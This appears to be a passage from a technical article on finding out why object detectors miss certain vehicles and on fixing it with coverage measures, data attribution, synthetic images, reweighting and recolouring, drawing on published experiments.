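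A simple measure of visibility compares the average brightness of the car's pixels, L₁, with that of a band of pixels around it, L₂:

contrast = |L₁ − L₂| / (L₁ + L₂).

If a dark green car has a brightness of 30 and the hedge behind it 36, the contrast is 6/66, or 0.09. A silver car with a brightness of 120 in the same place has a contrast of 0.54. If pixels on an evenly lit patch of road vary by 4 units from noise alone, the green car's difference of 6 from the hedge is faint. Pixels at the sensor's maximum value have lost detail that more training data can't restore. Raw sensor values are best for these measurements because many cameras brighten dark areas before saving an image.

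The tester then sorts the cars into bands of similar contrast and compares the miss rates for different colours within each band. If the detector still misses 20% of green cars and 4% of silver ones in the highest band, visibility doesn't explain the gap. If the gap disappears, visibility probably contributes, but the training data may still be part of the cause. Low-contrast cars may also be rare in the training set, and the detector might have learned to find them if it had seen more examples. The same uncertainty applies to flashing emergency lights.

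### Labelling the images again

People can answer part of this question by looking for the missed car themselves. If they find it in the same pixels the detector received, the image contains enough information. The tester should show them the image at the detector's input resolution and hide the original label. Mixing the missed cars with detected cars and empty stretches of road also helps keep people from assuming that every image contains a car.

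If the annotators agree with each other but not with the original label, the label is probably wrong, and the detector may have been right. If they disagree with each other, the image may be ambiguous. Suppose three of five people call a small pickup with a camper body a car, and two call it a truck. If that split is typical, even the best classifier will disagree with about 40% of the labels on such vehicles. This is part of the unavoidable risk that Metzen and colleagues subtract before calling an error systematic.

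The training labels need the same check. If annotators labelled three-wheeled vans as motorcycles, the detector has learned to do the same, and adding more vans labelled under the same instructions would reinforce the error. The training data would then be the cause, but because of wrong labels rather than a lack of vans.

If people recognise a three-wheeled van at once, the image is clear. But they have years of experience that the detector lacks, so its training set may still not have been enough for it to learn to recognise the van.

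### Model size and random seeds

To help decide whether the training data are the cause, an engineer can run the detector on its own training images. Suppose it misses 20% of new green cars. If it also misses 18% of the green cars it trained on, it hasn't fitted those examples. The model may be too small or the training too short, provided that the cars are visible and the labels correct. If it misses only 1% of the green cars it trained on, it did fit them, but they were probably too few or too similar to one another for it to detect new ones reliably.

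Training a larger model on the same data tests the effect of model size more directly. Both models should receive images of the same resolution, because extra pixels alone can make small cars easier to recognise. In the SCROD tests, for example, YOLOv5x6 always recognised the shrunken sedan that the smaller YOLOv5n failed to recognise. But a larger model's success doesn't completely rule out the data as a cause, since a small model might also have succeeded with more examples.

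Retraining the same model with different seeds shows how much the outcome depends on chance. If five retrained detectors miss 21%, 19%, 22%, 20% and 18% of the green cars, the data and training method consistently produce the failure. If they miss 5%, 38%, 11%, 6% and 40%, the average is still 20%, but the same data can produce both good and bad detectors. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. Adding green cars to the training data might still make the bad outcomes less likely.

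### Comparing errors with training frequency

If rarity causes the failures, the system should generally do worse on rare subgroups. To test this, the engineer counts the different cars in the training set for each combination of type and colour, and calculates the miss rate for each combination on test images. Miss rates of 24% for combinations with about 10 training cars, 12% for those with 100 and 6% for those with 1,000, for example, would suggest that frequency matters.

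Even if the detector misses more of the cars that are rare in the training set, this doesn't prove that rarity is the cause, because rare cars tend to be unusual in other ways. Sports cars are low, for example, and microcars fill few pixels. The engineer should therefore compare combinations of model and colour that have similar box sizes and contrast, or include those measurements in a regression. If the training set contains 15 green hatchbacks and 15 purple ones, and the detector misses 20% of the green ones but only 3% of the purple ones, rarity alone can't explain the difference.

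These counts usually omit some of the data the network learned from. Many detectors start from weights that someone else trained on a different dataset, which may have contained many green hatchbacks or none.

### Coverage of values, pairs and triples

Coverage is the share of attribute values, or of their combinations, that occur in a data set. For combinations of t values, the formula is

coverage = (combinations of t values in the data) / (possible combinations of t values).

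With four types of car, five colours and three viewing angles, there are 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 single values. There are 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of type and colour, 4 × 3 = 12 of type and angle, and 5 × 3 = 15 of colour and angle, or 47 in all. There are 4 × 5 × 3 = 60 triples. A data set that contains every single value, 38 of the pairs and 31 of the triples has this coverage:

| | Present | Possible | Coverage |
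|---|---|---|---|
| Single values | 12 | 12 | 100% |
| Pairs | 38 | 47 | 81% |
| Triples | 31 | 60 | 52% |

An engineer who checked only single values would see no gap. The list of missing combinations is more useful than the percentages. Suppose all nine missing pairs are combinations of type and colour. Each pair rules out three triples, one for each angle, so photographing those nine kinds of car, such as green vans, from all three angles would fill 27 of the 29 missing triples. In the other two, such as a red saloon seen from behind, every pair is present and only the full combination is missing.

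A second measure compares the training data with the data the detector will face. It is the share of combinations in the test data that the training data lack:

set difference = (combinations in the test data but not in the training data) / (combinations in the test data).

If the test data contain 40 pairs and 34 of them also occur in training, the set difference is 6/40, or 15%. Swapping the two data sets changes the result to 4/38, or 11%, because the training data contain 38 pairs, four of which are missing from the test data.

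### Whether coverage predicts errors

Coverage measures come from software testing, and Lanus, Kuhn and others adapted them to machine learning by adding the set difference. In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022), Cody, Lanus and colleagues tested whether the adapted measure predicts errors. They trained a network on 9,000 upright handwritten digits and tested it on digits rotated by up to 90 degrees.

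They described each image by four attributes: the digit, whether that digit has a closed loop, the amount of ink, and the image's square on a 25-square map. The map came from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then rebuilds it, so similar images lie close together on the map. Four attributes give each image six pairs of values, and the researchers counted an image as covered if all six pairs occurred in the upright digits.

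| Rotation | Accuracy | Test pairs absent from training | Training pairs absent from test | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on uncovered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 7% | 4% | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 75% | 5% | 6% | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 44% | 10% | 9% | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 27% | 7% | 15% | 31% | 10% |
| 75° | 20% | 7% | 25% | 24% | 9% |
| 90° | 17% | 9% | 28% | 21% | 9% |

The network did worse on uncovered images at every angle, so missing pairs are a reasonable guide to which test images will be hard. But at 90 degrees, the network also got 79% of the covered images wrong.

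The share of test pairs absent from training hardly tracks accuracy, although it is the figure an engineer would naturally use to look for gaps. It is 7% at rotations of 15, 60 and 75 degrees, while accuracy falls from 95% to 20%. The share of training pairs absent from the test set does rise steadily as accuracy falls. Cody and colleagues conclude that their results "clearly refute" critics who say that coverage has no correlation with error. That seems too strong, because any quantity that grows with rotation would correlate with accuracy in this experiment.

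The result depended on the choice of attributes. When the researchers left out the position on the map, the correlation between coverage and error disappeared, because rotating a digit barely changes the other attributes. The same could happen with cars if an engineer records only type and colour, because coverage will then be the same whether or not the training set contains any cars seen from behind.

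One response is to let a network learn the attributes. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* (2023) combines the same coverage measures with metric learning, which trains a network to place images of different classes far apart. This may help predict errors, but learned attributes often have no names, so nobody can tell from a gap in them which cars to photograph. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) cites an earlier failure analysis in which the data set with greater coverage produced the better model. However, comparing two data sets can't separate the effect of coverage from the effects of their other differences.

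### Why presence is not enough

Coverage counts a combination as present even if it occurs only once. Consider two training sets of 12,000 cars, both with 100% coverage of the 60 triples. One contains 200 cars for each triple. The other contains 399 cars for each of 30 triples and a single car for each of the other 30. If a green van seen from behind is one of the rare triples, a detector trained on the second set has only one example of it. If that van stood in deep shade, the detector has no example in good light.

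A simple improvement is to require a minimum number of different cars. If the minimum is 20, coverage stays at 100% for the balanced set and falls to 50% for the lopsided one. Counting cars is better than counting boxes, because 300 video frames of one parked van are close to a single example. The right minimum varies between detectors. It is the number of cars beyond which the miss rate stops falling, and the engineer can find it only by retraining with different numbers. Because a detector needs enough examples to learn from, covering arrays, which choose efficient test cases, would make poor training sets by themselves.

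A large dataset doesn't guarantee coverage either. Uselis and colleagues counted how often adjectives were paired with nouns in LAION-400M, a very large collection of captioned web images, and found that most possible pairs never occurred. Even plausible ones such as "tiny seat" were rare or absent.

### The Biased-Cars experiment

An audit of a finished data set can only correlate coverage with errors. In their experiment, Madan and colleagues instead varied the coverage of 25 combinations of car model and viewing angle, using a set of images called Biased-Cars. The five models, including a Ford Thunderbird and a Mitsubishi Lancer, appeared on city streets with varied paint, lighting, backgrounds and obstructions. The five ranges of viewing angle, from front to side, each spanned 18 degrees.

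The researchers built training sets from different numbers of the 20 combinations they had not withheld. Each set had 3,400 images and showed every model and every angle equally often, so only the pairings of models with angles changed. A set with 10 combinations had 340 images of each, and a set with all 20 had 170 of each.

The researchers trained networks from scratch to name the model and the range of angles, and repeated each training run three times. They scored the networks by the geometric mean of the two accuracies, so a weakness in one task lowers the score even if the network does well on the other. For example, a network that is right about the model 90% of the time and about the angle 40% of the time scores √(0.9 × 0.4) = 60%.

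As the number of training combinations rose, the score on 800 images of the withheld combinations improved substantially, and the score on new images of familiar combinations fell somewhat. With more combinations, the networks had fewer images of each, and each task was more varied. The two accuracies didn't always rise steadily when measured separately, which the researchers attribute to the random choice of combinations.

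A training set with more combinations is also more likely to show a car from an angle close to the withheld one. To rule out this explanation, the researchers built a series of training sets that started with the closest angles and added more and more distant ones. Performance on the withheld combinations still improved. They found the same pattern with several other network designs and with photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable.

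Network design also mattered. Two separate networks, one for the car model and one for the angle, did far better on withheld combinations than a network that shared its layers between the tasks. On familiar combinations, the shared network did as well or slightly better. A pair of narrow separate networks beat a shared network with eight times as many neurons, so size doesn't explain the separate networks' advantage.

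To look for a mechanism, they measured how specialised each neuron was. A neuron's selectivity for car models is

S = (a − b) / (a + b),

where a is its average activity for the model it responds to most and b its average for the others. Its invariance I is 1 minus the difference between its highest and lowest activity for that model across the angles. The specialisation score is √(S × I). A neuron that averages 0.8 for the Thunderbird and 0.2 for other cars, and varies between 0.7 and 0.9 across angles, has S = 0.6, I = 0.8 and a score of 0.69. Scores rose as the training set included more combinations, and they were higher in separate networks. This fits the idea that neurons which recognise a Thunderbird from any angle help with new combinations, although a correlation can't prove it.

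The experiment is strong evidence that missing combinations in the training data can cause failures, since the researchers created the gaps themselves. But a detector only has to find cars, not tell a Thunderbird from a Lancer, so a missing combination may affect it less. The experiment also paired car models with viewing angles, not colours.

### How many combinations are enough

Uselis and colleagues varied the share of combinations included in training over a wider range, mostly with simple shapes and coloured digits. When training included less than 10% of the combinations, networks did no better than chance on the rest. With 25% to 75%, accuracy on unseen combinations reached 60% to 80%, and with more than 75% it exceeded 90% on most of the data sets. The training set in the example above had 11 of 20 pairs of type and colour, or 55%, which falls in the middle range. The reported accuracies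 are probably too high, because the researchers used the unseen combinations to choose the best point in each training run.

Some attributes were much easier to transfer than others. When each attribute had three values and training included two of the three pairings, accuracy at recognising digits fell by about 78% on unseen pairings of digit and colour. In other data sets, accuracy fell by 17% for the colour of an object and by 3% for the orientation of a shape.

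They also found that with four times as many images of the same combinations, accuracy was still 60% to 80% lower on unseen combinations. That test was extreme, because each value occurred in only one combination. If every red shape is a square and every square is red, a network can use either colour or shape as a cue, and seeing more red squares won't help it distinguish the two. Attributes rarely overlap so completely in real data sets, so adding ordinary photographs might help somewhat more there.

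Pretrained models did better than networks trained from scratch, but they also improved as the final classifier's training set covered more combinations. CLIP was best with colours, and DINOv2, which was trained on images without captions, was best with shapes.

Part of the remaining failure comes from the network, not the data. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero and Barbiero (2025) trained more than 5,000 vision models and proposed a design that keeps the attributes separate. It improved accuracy by 23.43% over standard designs and used 16% more parameters, compared with 600% more for fully separate networks. This is consistent with the advantage of separate networks on Biased-Cars. If a detector fails on green vans because it has never seen one, an engineer could in principle change either the data or the network.

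### Adding or removing the suspected images

To test a particular detector, an engineer can run a small version of Madan and colleagues' Biased-Cars experiment. If a lack of green cars in the training data caused the errors, adding green cars should lower the miss rate on green cars by more than adding the same number of ordinary cars. This result would be good evidence but not conclusive. Extra green cars might help even if poor contrast caused the errors, because the detector would learn to make better use of faint outlines.

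The reverse experiment, which makes a common colour rare, removes much of that doubt. It requires computing time but no new photographs. Suppose that 1% of the training cars are green and 8% are red, and that the detector misses 4% of red cars. The engineer replaces enough red cars with cars of other common colours to bring red down to 1%, then retrains with several seeds. If the detector now misses about 20% of red cars, rarity is enough to explain the failure on green ones. If it misses 5%, something else about green cars makes them hard to detect.

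### Tracing an error to training images

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training image contributed to a particular prediction. The ideal measure for training image i is

influence(i) = (loss on the test image after training without i) − (loss after training with i).

A positive value means that the image helped. Calculating this directly means retraining once for every image. With 100,000 images and 10 hours per run, that would take 114 years on one machine. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes the classical shortcut, which estimates the effect of giving one training image slightly more weight. For the removal of one image out of n, the estimate is

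influence(i) ≈ gᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ / n,

where g and gᵢ are the gradients of the loss on the test image and on training image i, which describe how the loss responds to small changes in the network's weights. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. A network with 10 million weights has a matrix of 100 trillion entries, so practical methods have to approximate it.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses a simpler score, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. If the score is strongly negative, one more training step on that image should increase the error. In one example, a classifier mistook a sheep for a dog, and the two most influential training images were one of a dalmatian and one of a dog with a sheep. The method also marks the regions of the training images that contributed to the mistake.

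When a detector calls a yellow van a bus, such a list could help to identify the cause. If the most harmful training images are correctly labelled yellow buses, the detector has probably learned a misleading cue. If they are yellow vans mislabelled as buses, the labels are at fault. But attribution can only list images that are in the training set, so it can't directly show that yellow vans are missing from it. At best, the lack of any helpful image hints at a gap.

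The rankings can also be wrong. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) finds that TRAK, a popular method, can separate images with a large influence from those with a small one, but its exact ranking can differ a lot from the true one. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) examines methods that follow the whole training run. These methods make errors when their formula doesn't match the optimiser, batch composition or learning-rate schedule the engineers used. Rounding and small random differences between runs on graphics processors add errors that a better algorithm generally can't remove.

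Computing time is becoming less of an obstacle. *Traceprop* (Nautival, 2026) recorded the necessary gradients during training, which added 2.6% to the time needed to fine-tune a language model with a billion parameters. But in tests with deliberately wrong labels, gradient attribution was no better at finding them than much simpler scores, such as the similarity between the network's internal representations of two examples. If the same holds for detectors, an engineer may do just as well by looking at the training cars that most resemble the missed one. With either method, the images found are only possible causes, and the way to check them is to remove them and retrain.

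### What rules and standards require

The current text of the EU's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires training, validation and test data for systems it classes as high-risk to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Where that purpose requires it, the data must also reflect the geographical and other particular conditions in which the system will operate. Developers must identify data gaps that prevent compliance and work out how to address them. The article sets no minimum coverage and prescribes no way to measure it. A table of pairs and triples with the number of cars in each would help to document the gaps, but the article does not make such a table sufficient for compliance.

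These duties don't apply yet. According to the 2026 amendments on EUR-Lex, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I.

Cars are largely exempt from Article 10 of the EU's AI Act. *Annex I* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists the EU's vehicle-approval laws in Section B, and the amended Act does not apply Article 10 to products in that section. Article 10 can still affect cars indirectly, because the vehicle-safety regulation on EUR-Lex requires the European Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes technical rules for AI safety components in automated vehicles.

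Two documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) also concern this kind of failure. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a hardware or software fault, such as when a detector works as designed but misses a three-wheeled van.

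## Changing the training data and checking the result

When the evidence suggests that the training data has too few green cars, an engineer can photograph more, generate images of them, give the existing images more weight or recolour other cars. Suppose a training set contains 10,000 cars, 100 of them green, and the engineer wants to raise the green share to 5%.

| Change | Cars in the set | Green share | Different green cars |
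|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 1% | 100 |
| Replace 400 other cars with new green ones | 10,000 | 5% | 500 |
| Add 421 new green cars | 10,421 | 5% | 521 |
| Count each green car 5.2 times | 10,000 | 5% after weighting | 100 |
| Recolour 400 of the other cars | 10,000 | 5% | 500, but no new shapes or scenes |

Replacing some of the training images suits experiments because the set stays the same size, as in the 5% and 10% replacements by Fremont and colleagues, so an improvement can't come from having more data. But it also removes ordinary images that may have been useful. Adding images avoids this, though a fair comparison then needs another detector trained with 421 extra cars of ordinary colours.

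### Collecting real examples

New photographs of the cars missing from the training data are the safest addition, because the paint, the light and the camera are all real. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which even a few real images substantially improved detectors trained mostly on synthetic ones. The real images may help by correcting a detector's reliance on faults found only in the synthetic images.

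In *Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data*, Tremblay, Prakash and colleagues (2018) trained a car detector on rendered cars, and it reached an average precision of 78.1 on real street photographs. Further training on 6,000 real photographs raised this to 98.5. The added photographs came from the same data set as the test images, so photographs from another city would probably have helped less.

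The main drawback of photographing rare cars is the time and expense. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026), a study of robots that recognise injuries, reports that about four hours of staging and photography typically produced 8 to 16 usable images. At that rate, 400 images would take 100 to 200 hours. Image generators produced at least 2,000 images per class in under 48 hours on one graphics processor. Rare cars should be easier to photograph than staged injuries, but someone still has to find and hire them.

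Real photographs can also fail to help if they all come from one kind of place. If every three-wheeled van in the new images stands on grass at a collectors' meeting, the detector may learn to rely on the grass to recognise the van. The test will also be misleading if the same van appears in both the training and test sets. The injury study avoided this by splitting its data by person instead of by image, and a car study should split by vehicle.

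### Adding generated vehicles

In *Domain-Compatible Synthetic Data Generation for Emergency Vehicle Detection* (2023), Khullar, Sokhandan and colleagues at Amazon tested generated training images of emergency vehicles, which are rare in most driving data. They started with 5,215 real images, of which only 215 showed ambulances, fire engines or police cars. They used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, in two ways. They either painted a new emergency vehicle into a real street, or kept a real emergency vehicle and changed the scene around it or the weather and light in the whole image. For comparison, they flipped, blurred or otherwise altered the real images of emergency vehicles. Each method supplied about 1,875 extra images.

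The table gives the mean average precision on real images of emergency vehicles, using the strict COCO convention.

| Detector | Real images only | With standard alterations | With generated vehicles | With real vehicles in changed scenes | With both generated sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 7.5 | 20.5 | 17.7 | 29.7 | 36.8 |
| EfficientDet | 5.6 | 14.2 | 18.0 | 20.3 | 28.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 17.7 | 25.6 | 18.9 | 41.9 | 43.4 |
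| YOLOX | 11.2 | 15.7 | 22.9 | 33.3 | 41.8 |
| Deformable DETR | 42.7 | 44.0 | 51.5 | 64.2 | 66.2 |

Training images of real vehicles in changed scenes improved all five detectors by 6 to 20 points more than the same number of images with standard alterations. Images of generated vehicles gave worse results than standard alterations on SSD and Faster R-CNN. Khullar and colleagues suggest this was because the generator drew emergency vehicles from many countries, while the test images all came from Southern California. Such a mismatch is a serious risk for rare cars, because a generated lime-green hatchback helps only if it resembles the ones on the road. The generator also made more obvious mistakes, including a toy-sized police car and a flying car.

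Scores for ordinary vehicles also rose with both generated sets, by between 1 and 24 points depending on the detector. Standard alterations raised them for all five detectors too, although the researchers list no ordinary vehicles among the added images. Part of the improvement in both groups may therefore come from training on more images, and a control with additional ordinary images would have shown how much.

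More recent work puts greater effort into rejecting bad images. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VERIA*, inserted rare objects into nuScenes, a driving data set with camera images and measurements from LiDAR, a laser sensor that records distances as a cloud of points. Their system works in four steps:

1. A vision-language model picks a subtype, such as an excavator, and describes its appearance and dimensions.
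2. An image generator paints the object into a real street scene.
3. A vision-language model checks that the object is of the right kind, has a plausible size and position, and shows no visible faults.
4. Another model estimates the object's depth and converts it into LiDAR points, and the system rejects objects whose size differs from the description by more than 50%.

Between 71% and 77% of the objects passed both checks. The table gives the average precision of BEVFusion, a detector that uses both sensors. Lee and colleagues tested four versions of their system and averaged three training runs for each.

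| Class | Without inserted objects | With them, range over four versions |
|---|---|---|
| Construction vehicles | 28.4 | 30.1 to 31.3 |
| Motorcycles | 69.9 | 71.8 to 73.2 |
| Bicycles | 54.0 | 58.8 to 60.3 |
| All ten classes | 64.4 | 65.7 to 66.2 |

In the version with the best overall score, the three rare classes account for about two thirds of the gain, so the other seven also improved slightly on average. The study gives no result for BEVFusion with copies of real rare objects pasted into the scenes, which would take fewer resources. It does make that comparison for a LiDAR-only detector, where using generated objects instead raised the overall score from 62.5 to between 62.9 and 63.2. With generated objects but neither check, the LiDAR detector did worse than with pasted copies.

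Each candidate takes about 3.8 seconds to process on an A100 graphics processor. The 550,098 candidates for nuScenes would take about 580 hours on one processor, or three days on the eight that the researchers used. Processing several images at once on each processor would shorten this.

As with test images, generators may draw the rarest vehicles worst. *FrozenDrive* (2026) notes that bicycles appear only about 2.3% as often as cars in nuScenes, and that this imbalance makes generated images of rare classes less faithful. Labels from simulators can also cause problems, because simulators and people draw boxes differently. In *Synth It Like KITTI*, Marcus, Vogel and colleagues (2025) trained a LiDAR car detector on simulated drives and found that how tightly the boxes fitted the cars mattered. After they adjusted the boxes, fine-tuning on a small share of the real data almost matched training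 on all of it.

### Giving existing images more weight

Reweighting changes how much each image contributes to the training loss. The simplest weight for a subgroup is its desired share divided by its current share. In the example, this is 5%/1% = 5 for green cars and 95%/99% = 0.96 for the others, so each green car counts 5.2 times as much as a car of another colour.

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, adjusts the weights during training. It looks for the network weights θ that minimise the loss of whichever subgroup z is currently worst:

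minimise over θ: max over z of R(z; θ).

After each step, the algorithm multiplies a subgroup's weight by exp(η × its loss), where η is a small constant, and rescales all the weights to add up to 1. With η = 0.1, a loss of 0.2 multiplies the weight by 1.02 and a loss of 1.0 multiplies it by 1.11. The subgroup with the higher loss therefore gains influence until its loss falls.

Reweighting needs no new images, but group DRO needs attribute labels for the training images. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, tested group DRO on UrbanCars, a set of composite images in which a classifier has to tell "urban" cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from "country" cars, such as trucks and vans. The background matches the type of car in 95% of the training images, and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, also matches it in 95%. Only 0.25% of the images have both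 a mismatched background and a mismatched object. Group DRO raised accuracy on that combination from 28.4% with ordinary training to 75.2%, but lowered accuracy on images distributed like the training set from 97.6% to 91.6%.

Another way to balance the data is to discard images from the common groups, but cutting all four combinations to the size of the rarest would leave only 1% of the training set. A method of this kind scored only 71.1% on images distributed like the training set and 64.8% on the rarest combination.

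Weighting cannot help with a kind of car that is absent from the training set. When there are very few examples, a high weight magnifies every labelling mistake. If the worst subgroup is black cars on unlit roads, group DRO may keep raising its weight even though no detector could find many of those cars. Weights also lose their effect once a network fits every training image almost perfectly, because five times a loss near zero is still near zero. Engineers therefore usually combine group DRO with strong regularisation or stop training early. The experiments on memorisation suggest that strong regularisation may harm rare cars, so its effect on them needs measuring.

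### When one repair makes another problem worse

Group DRO performed much worse on UrbanCars when it had labels for only one of the two misleading cues. The table gives the accuracy on each combination.

| Training method | Same mix as in training | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Group DRO, labels for both | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |
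| Group DRO, background labels only | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Group DRO, object labels only | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | 94.6% | 94.0% | 90.8% |

With background labels only, the network did better on unusual backgrounds but 17 points worse on unusual objects. With object labels only, it did 18 points worse on unusual backgrounds. Li and colleagues found the same trade-off with many other methods.

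The paper's own method, Last Layer Ensemble, largely avoided this problem. It makes one set of images with swapped backgrounds and another with swapped objects, and trains a separate final layer of the network on each set. A small classifier estimates which kind of change a new image shows and weights the layers accordingly. The engineer still has to know both cues in advance, and swapping them was unusually easy because the images were already composites.

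Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains the trade-off with a simple linear model. Each cue has a strength s = log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of training images in which the cue agrees with the label. The model classifies a group of images correctly if

strength of the real feature + strengths of the cues that agree − strengths of the cues that disagree > 0.

Suppose that body shape agrees with the label in 90% of images (s = 2.2), and that background and object each agree in 95% (s = 2.9). For a car with an unusual background and a usual object, the sum is 2.2 + 2.9 − 2.9 = 2.2, so the answer is right. If the engineer removes the network's dependence on the object, the sum falls to 2.2 − 2.9 = −0.7 and the answer becomes wrong, because the object no longer offsets the misleading background. For a car with both an unusual background and an unusual object, the same change raises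 the sum from −3.7 to −0.7, but the answer is still wrong.

In this model, removing a cue never makes the worst group worse, but it can cause errors on another group that was previously classified correctly. An engineer who tracks only the worst group could miss this. Similarly, if a detector relies on both paint and a road under the car, teaching it to ignore paint could make it worse at finding cars on grass.

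Alavi also calculates how many faulty edits the linear model can tolerate. A faulty edit changes the object itself but keeps the old label, as when an editor turns a van into a hatchback while changing the background. If p is now the share of images in which the real feature agrees with the label, and R is the total strength of the cues the engineer hasn't removed, the limit is

δ = (p − 1 / (1 + e^(−R))) / (2p − 1).

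If p is 95% and one cue remains that agrees with the label in 80% of images, the limit on faulty edits is 17%. With two such cues, the limit falls to 1%. When the training data contained no noise, a single faulty edit among 1,000 examples reduced accuracy on the worst group to zero after 873 training steps, although regularisation restored some tolerance.

These percentages are only illustrative because real detectors are not linear, but they are still a good reason to check edited images before training. If a person inspects 100 randomly chosen edits and finds no faults, the true share of faulty edits is probably below 3%.

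### Recolouring, and when colour matters

Recolouring changes the paint of cars in existing images and keeps their bounding boxes. It takes almost no effort once software has outlined the paint, and it breaks any link between colour and car type or location. It can't add body shapes that are missing from the data, and a badly recoloured car may have reflections that no real paint would produce.

Many training programs use a cruder method that randomly shifts the colours of the whole image. Like a channel swap, this may turn a red car green but barely changes white, grey, silver and black cars. It can also teach a network to ignore colour altogether.

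Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) demonstrated this harm in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, using robot arms that follow written instructions. To make the robots less sensitive to coloured spotlights, they varied hue over its full range during training, along with saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness. This worked well when colour was irrelevant to the task. Success at putting a ball in a bin rose from 0% to 67.5% under a spotlight chosen to disrupt the robot.

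They then asked the robot to choose between a red and a blue ball under normal light. Success fell from 78.8% without the colour changes to 48.8% with them, and in 90% of the failures the robot grasped the wrong ball. With 80 trials for each version, the 30-point drop is about four times its standard error. On a harder choice between red and pink objects, success fell from 65% to 50%, but that drop could be chance because each version had only 40 trials, with 26 and 20 successes. A second robot model's success with the red and blue balls fell from 47.5% to 40.0%, which could also be chance.

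A test with grey images supports the explanation that the network trained with random colours had stopped using colour. In one set of simulated tasks, removing all colour from the camera images cut the original network's success rate from 81.2% to 0%. The network trained with random colours scored 79.4% with colour and 80.1% without it. An engineer can run the same test on a detector in minutes.

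When Watanabe and colleagues left hue unchanged and varied only the other properties, success rose to 95.0% on red and blue balls and to 82.5% on red and pink objects. The robot also remained robust to spotlights.

That solution wouldn't suit a detector that misses green cars, because it needs training on more hues. The engineer should instead recolour only the paint of ordinary cars, and leave school buses, police cars, taxis, brake lights and emergency lights as they are. Recolouring a police car wouldn't make its label wrong if the detector's only class is "car", but a later part of the system may need to recognise it as a police car, and both parts often share the same network.

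### Randomising textures

Domain randomisation goes much further than repainting cars in realistic colours. It varies the simulated world so widely and unrealistically that real photographs should look like just another variation. In 2018, Tremblay and colleagues ran an early test of this idea on car detection. They placed 36 models of sedans and hatchbacks at random in front of unrelated photographs, covered them with textures from a set of 8,000, added random lights, and scattered geometric shapes around them. Their software rendered 30 images a second, so the 100,000 images in the main experiment would have taken just under an hour.

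They compared these images with Virtual KITTI, a careful imitation of the streets in the KITTI data set, and tested the detectors on 500 real KITTI photographs.

| Detector | Trained on randomised images | Trained on Virtual KITTI |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 78.1 | 79.7 |
| R-FCN | 71.5 | 64.6 |
| SSD | 46.3 | 36.1 |

Training on randomised images gave better results for two of the three detectors, even though the images looked nothing like the test photographs. But there were also 40 times as many of them, so the improvement could come from variety, quantity or both. The researchers stopped training when the score on the test photographs levelled off and reported the best result, which makes all the scores somewhat too high.

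Their tests of individual settings are more useful for judging the effects of colour and finish. In a smaller experiment, full randomisation scored 73.7, compared with 71.5 with half as many textures, 69.0 with no random textures and 67.6 with fixed lighting. A detector trained only on the 6,000 real photographs scored 96.4, about two points less than one trained on randomised images first and then on the photographs.

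Randomisation gave less precise detections when the threshold was low enough to find nearly every car. The researchers suggest that random placement loses the context of real streets, such as rows of parked cars. *Structured Domain Randomization* (2018) restored some of that context and reported better vehicle detection on KITTI than other synthetic data sets. Neither study tested whether random textures help with rare paint colours. Random textures remove any useful information in a vehicle's colour, so they are a poor choice for recognising emergency vehicles.

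### How varied, and how many

Adding training images that are too similar to one failure can cause another kind of overfitting. In the study by Fremont and colleagues, altered copies of a single failed image lowered precision, while varied images of close cars raised it. An engineer fixing a failure on green hatchbacks seen from behind at night should therefore add images that cover several hatchback models, shades of green, angles, distances and streets, and include a few green cars of other types.

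More variety in the training data doesn't always improve detection. Lee and colleagues measured variety as the share of real objects that closely resemble at least one generated object. For bicycles, this share was 89% to 91% with their method, VERIA, and 79% with PGT-Aug, an earlier method that inserts 3D models built from recorded views. Yet the LiDAR-only detector reached the same average precision on bicycles (59.9) with PGT-Aug as with the best version of VERIA. Hofmeijer and colleagues conclude from several studies that variety often matters more than realism, but add that wider coverage can't guarantee good results in use because nobody can anticipate every variation.

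The right proportion of rendered to real images is also uncertain. In *Object Detection for Autonomous Driving in Chinese Rural Scenes*, Zhu, Lin and Wu (2026) trained 13 detectors on 4,200 real images, then added 2,100 or 4,200 rendered ones. The images included vehicles that are rare in most driving data, such as electric tricycles. The table gives the mean average precision on 517 real images at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

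| Detector | Real images only | Plus 2,100 rendered | Plus 4,200 rendered |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 73.3 | 75.8 | 70.7 |
| YOLOv8m | 71.4 | 73.6 | 69.9 |
| YOLO26m | 70.7 | 70.8 | 71.0 |
| YOLOv5mu | 74.7 | 74.3 | 70.4 |
| RT-DETR-L | 73.6 | 69.2 | 69.1 |
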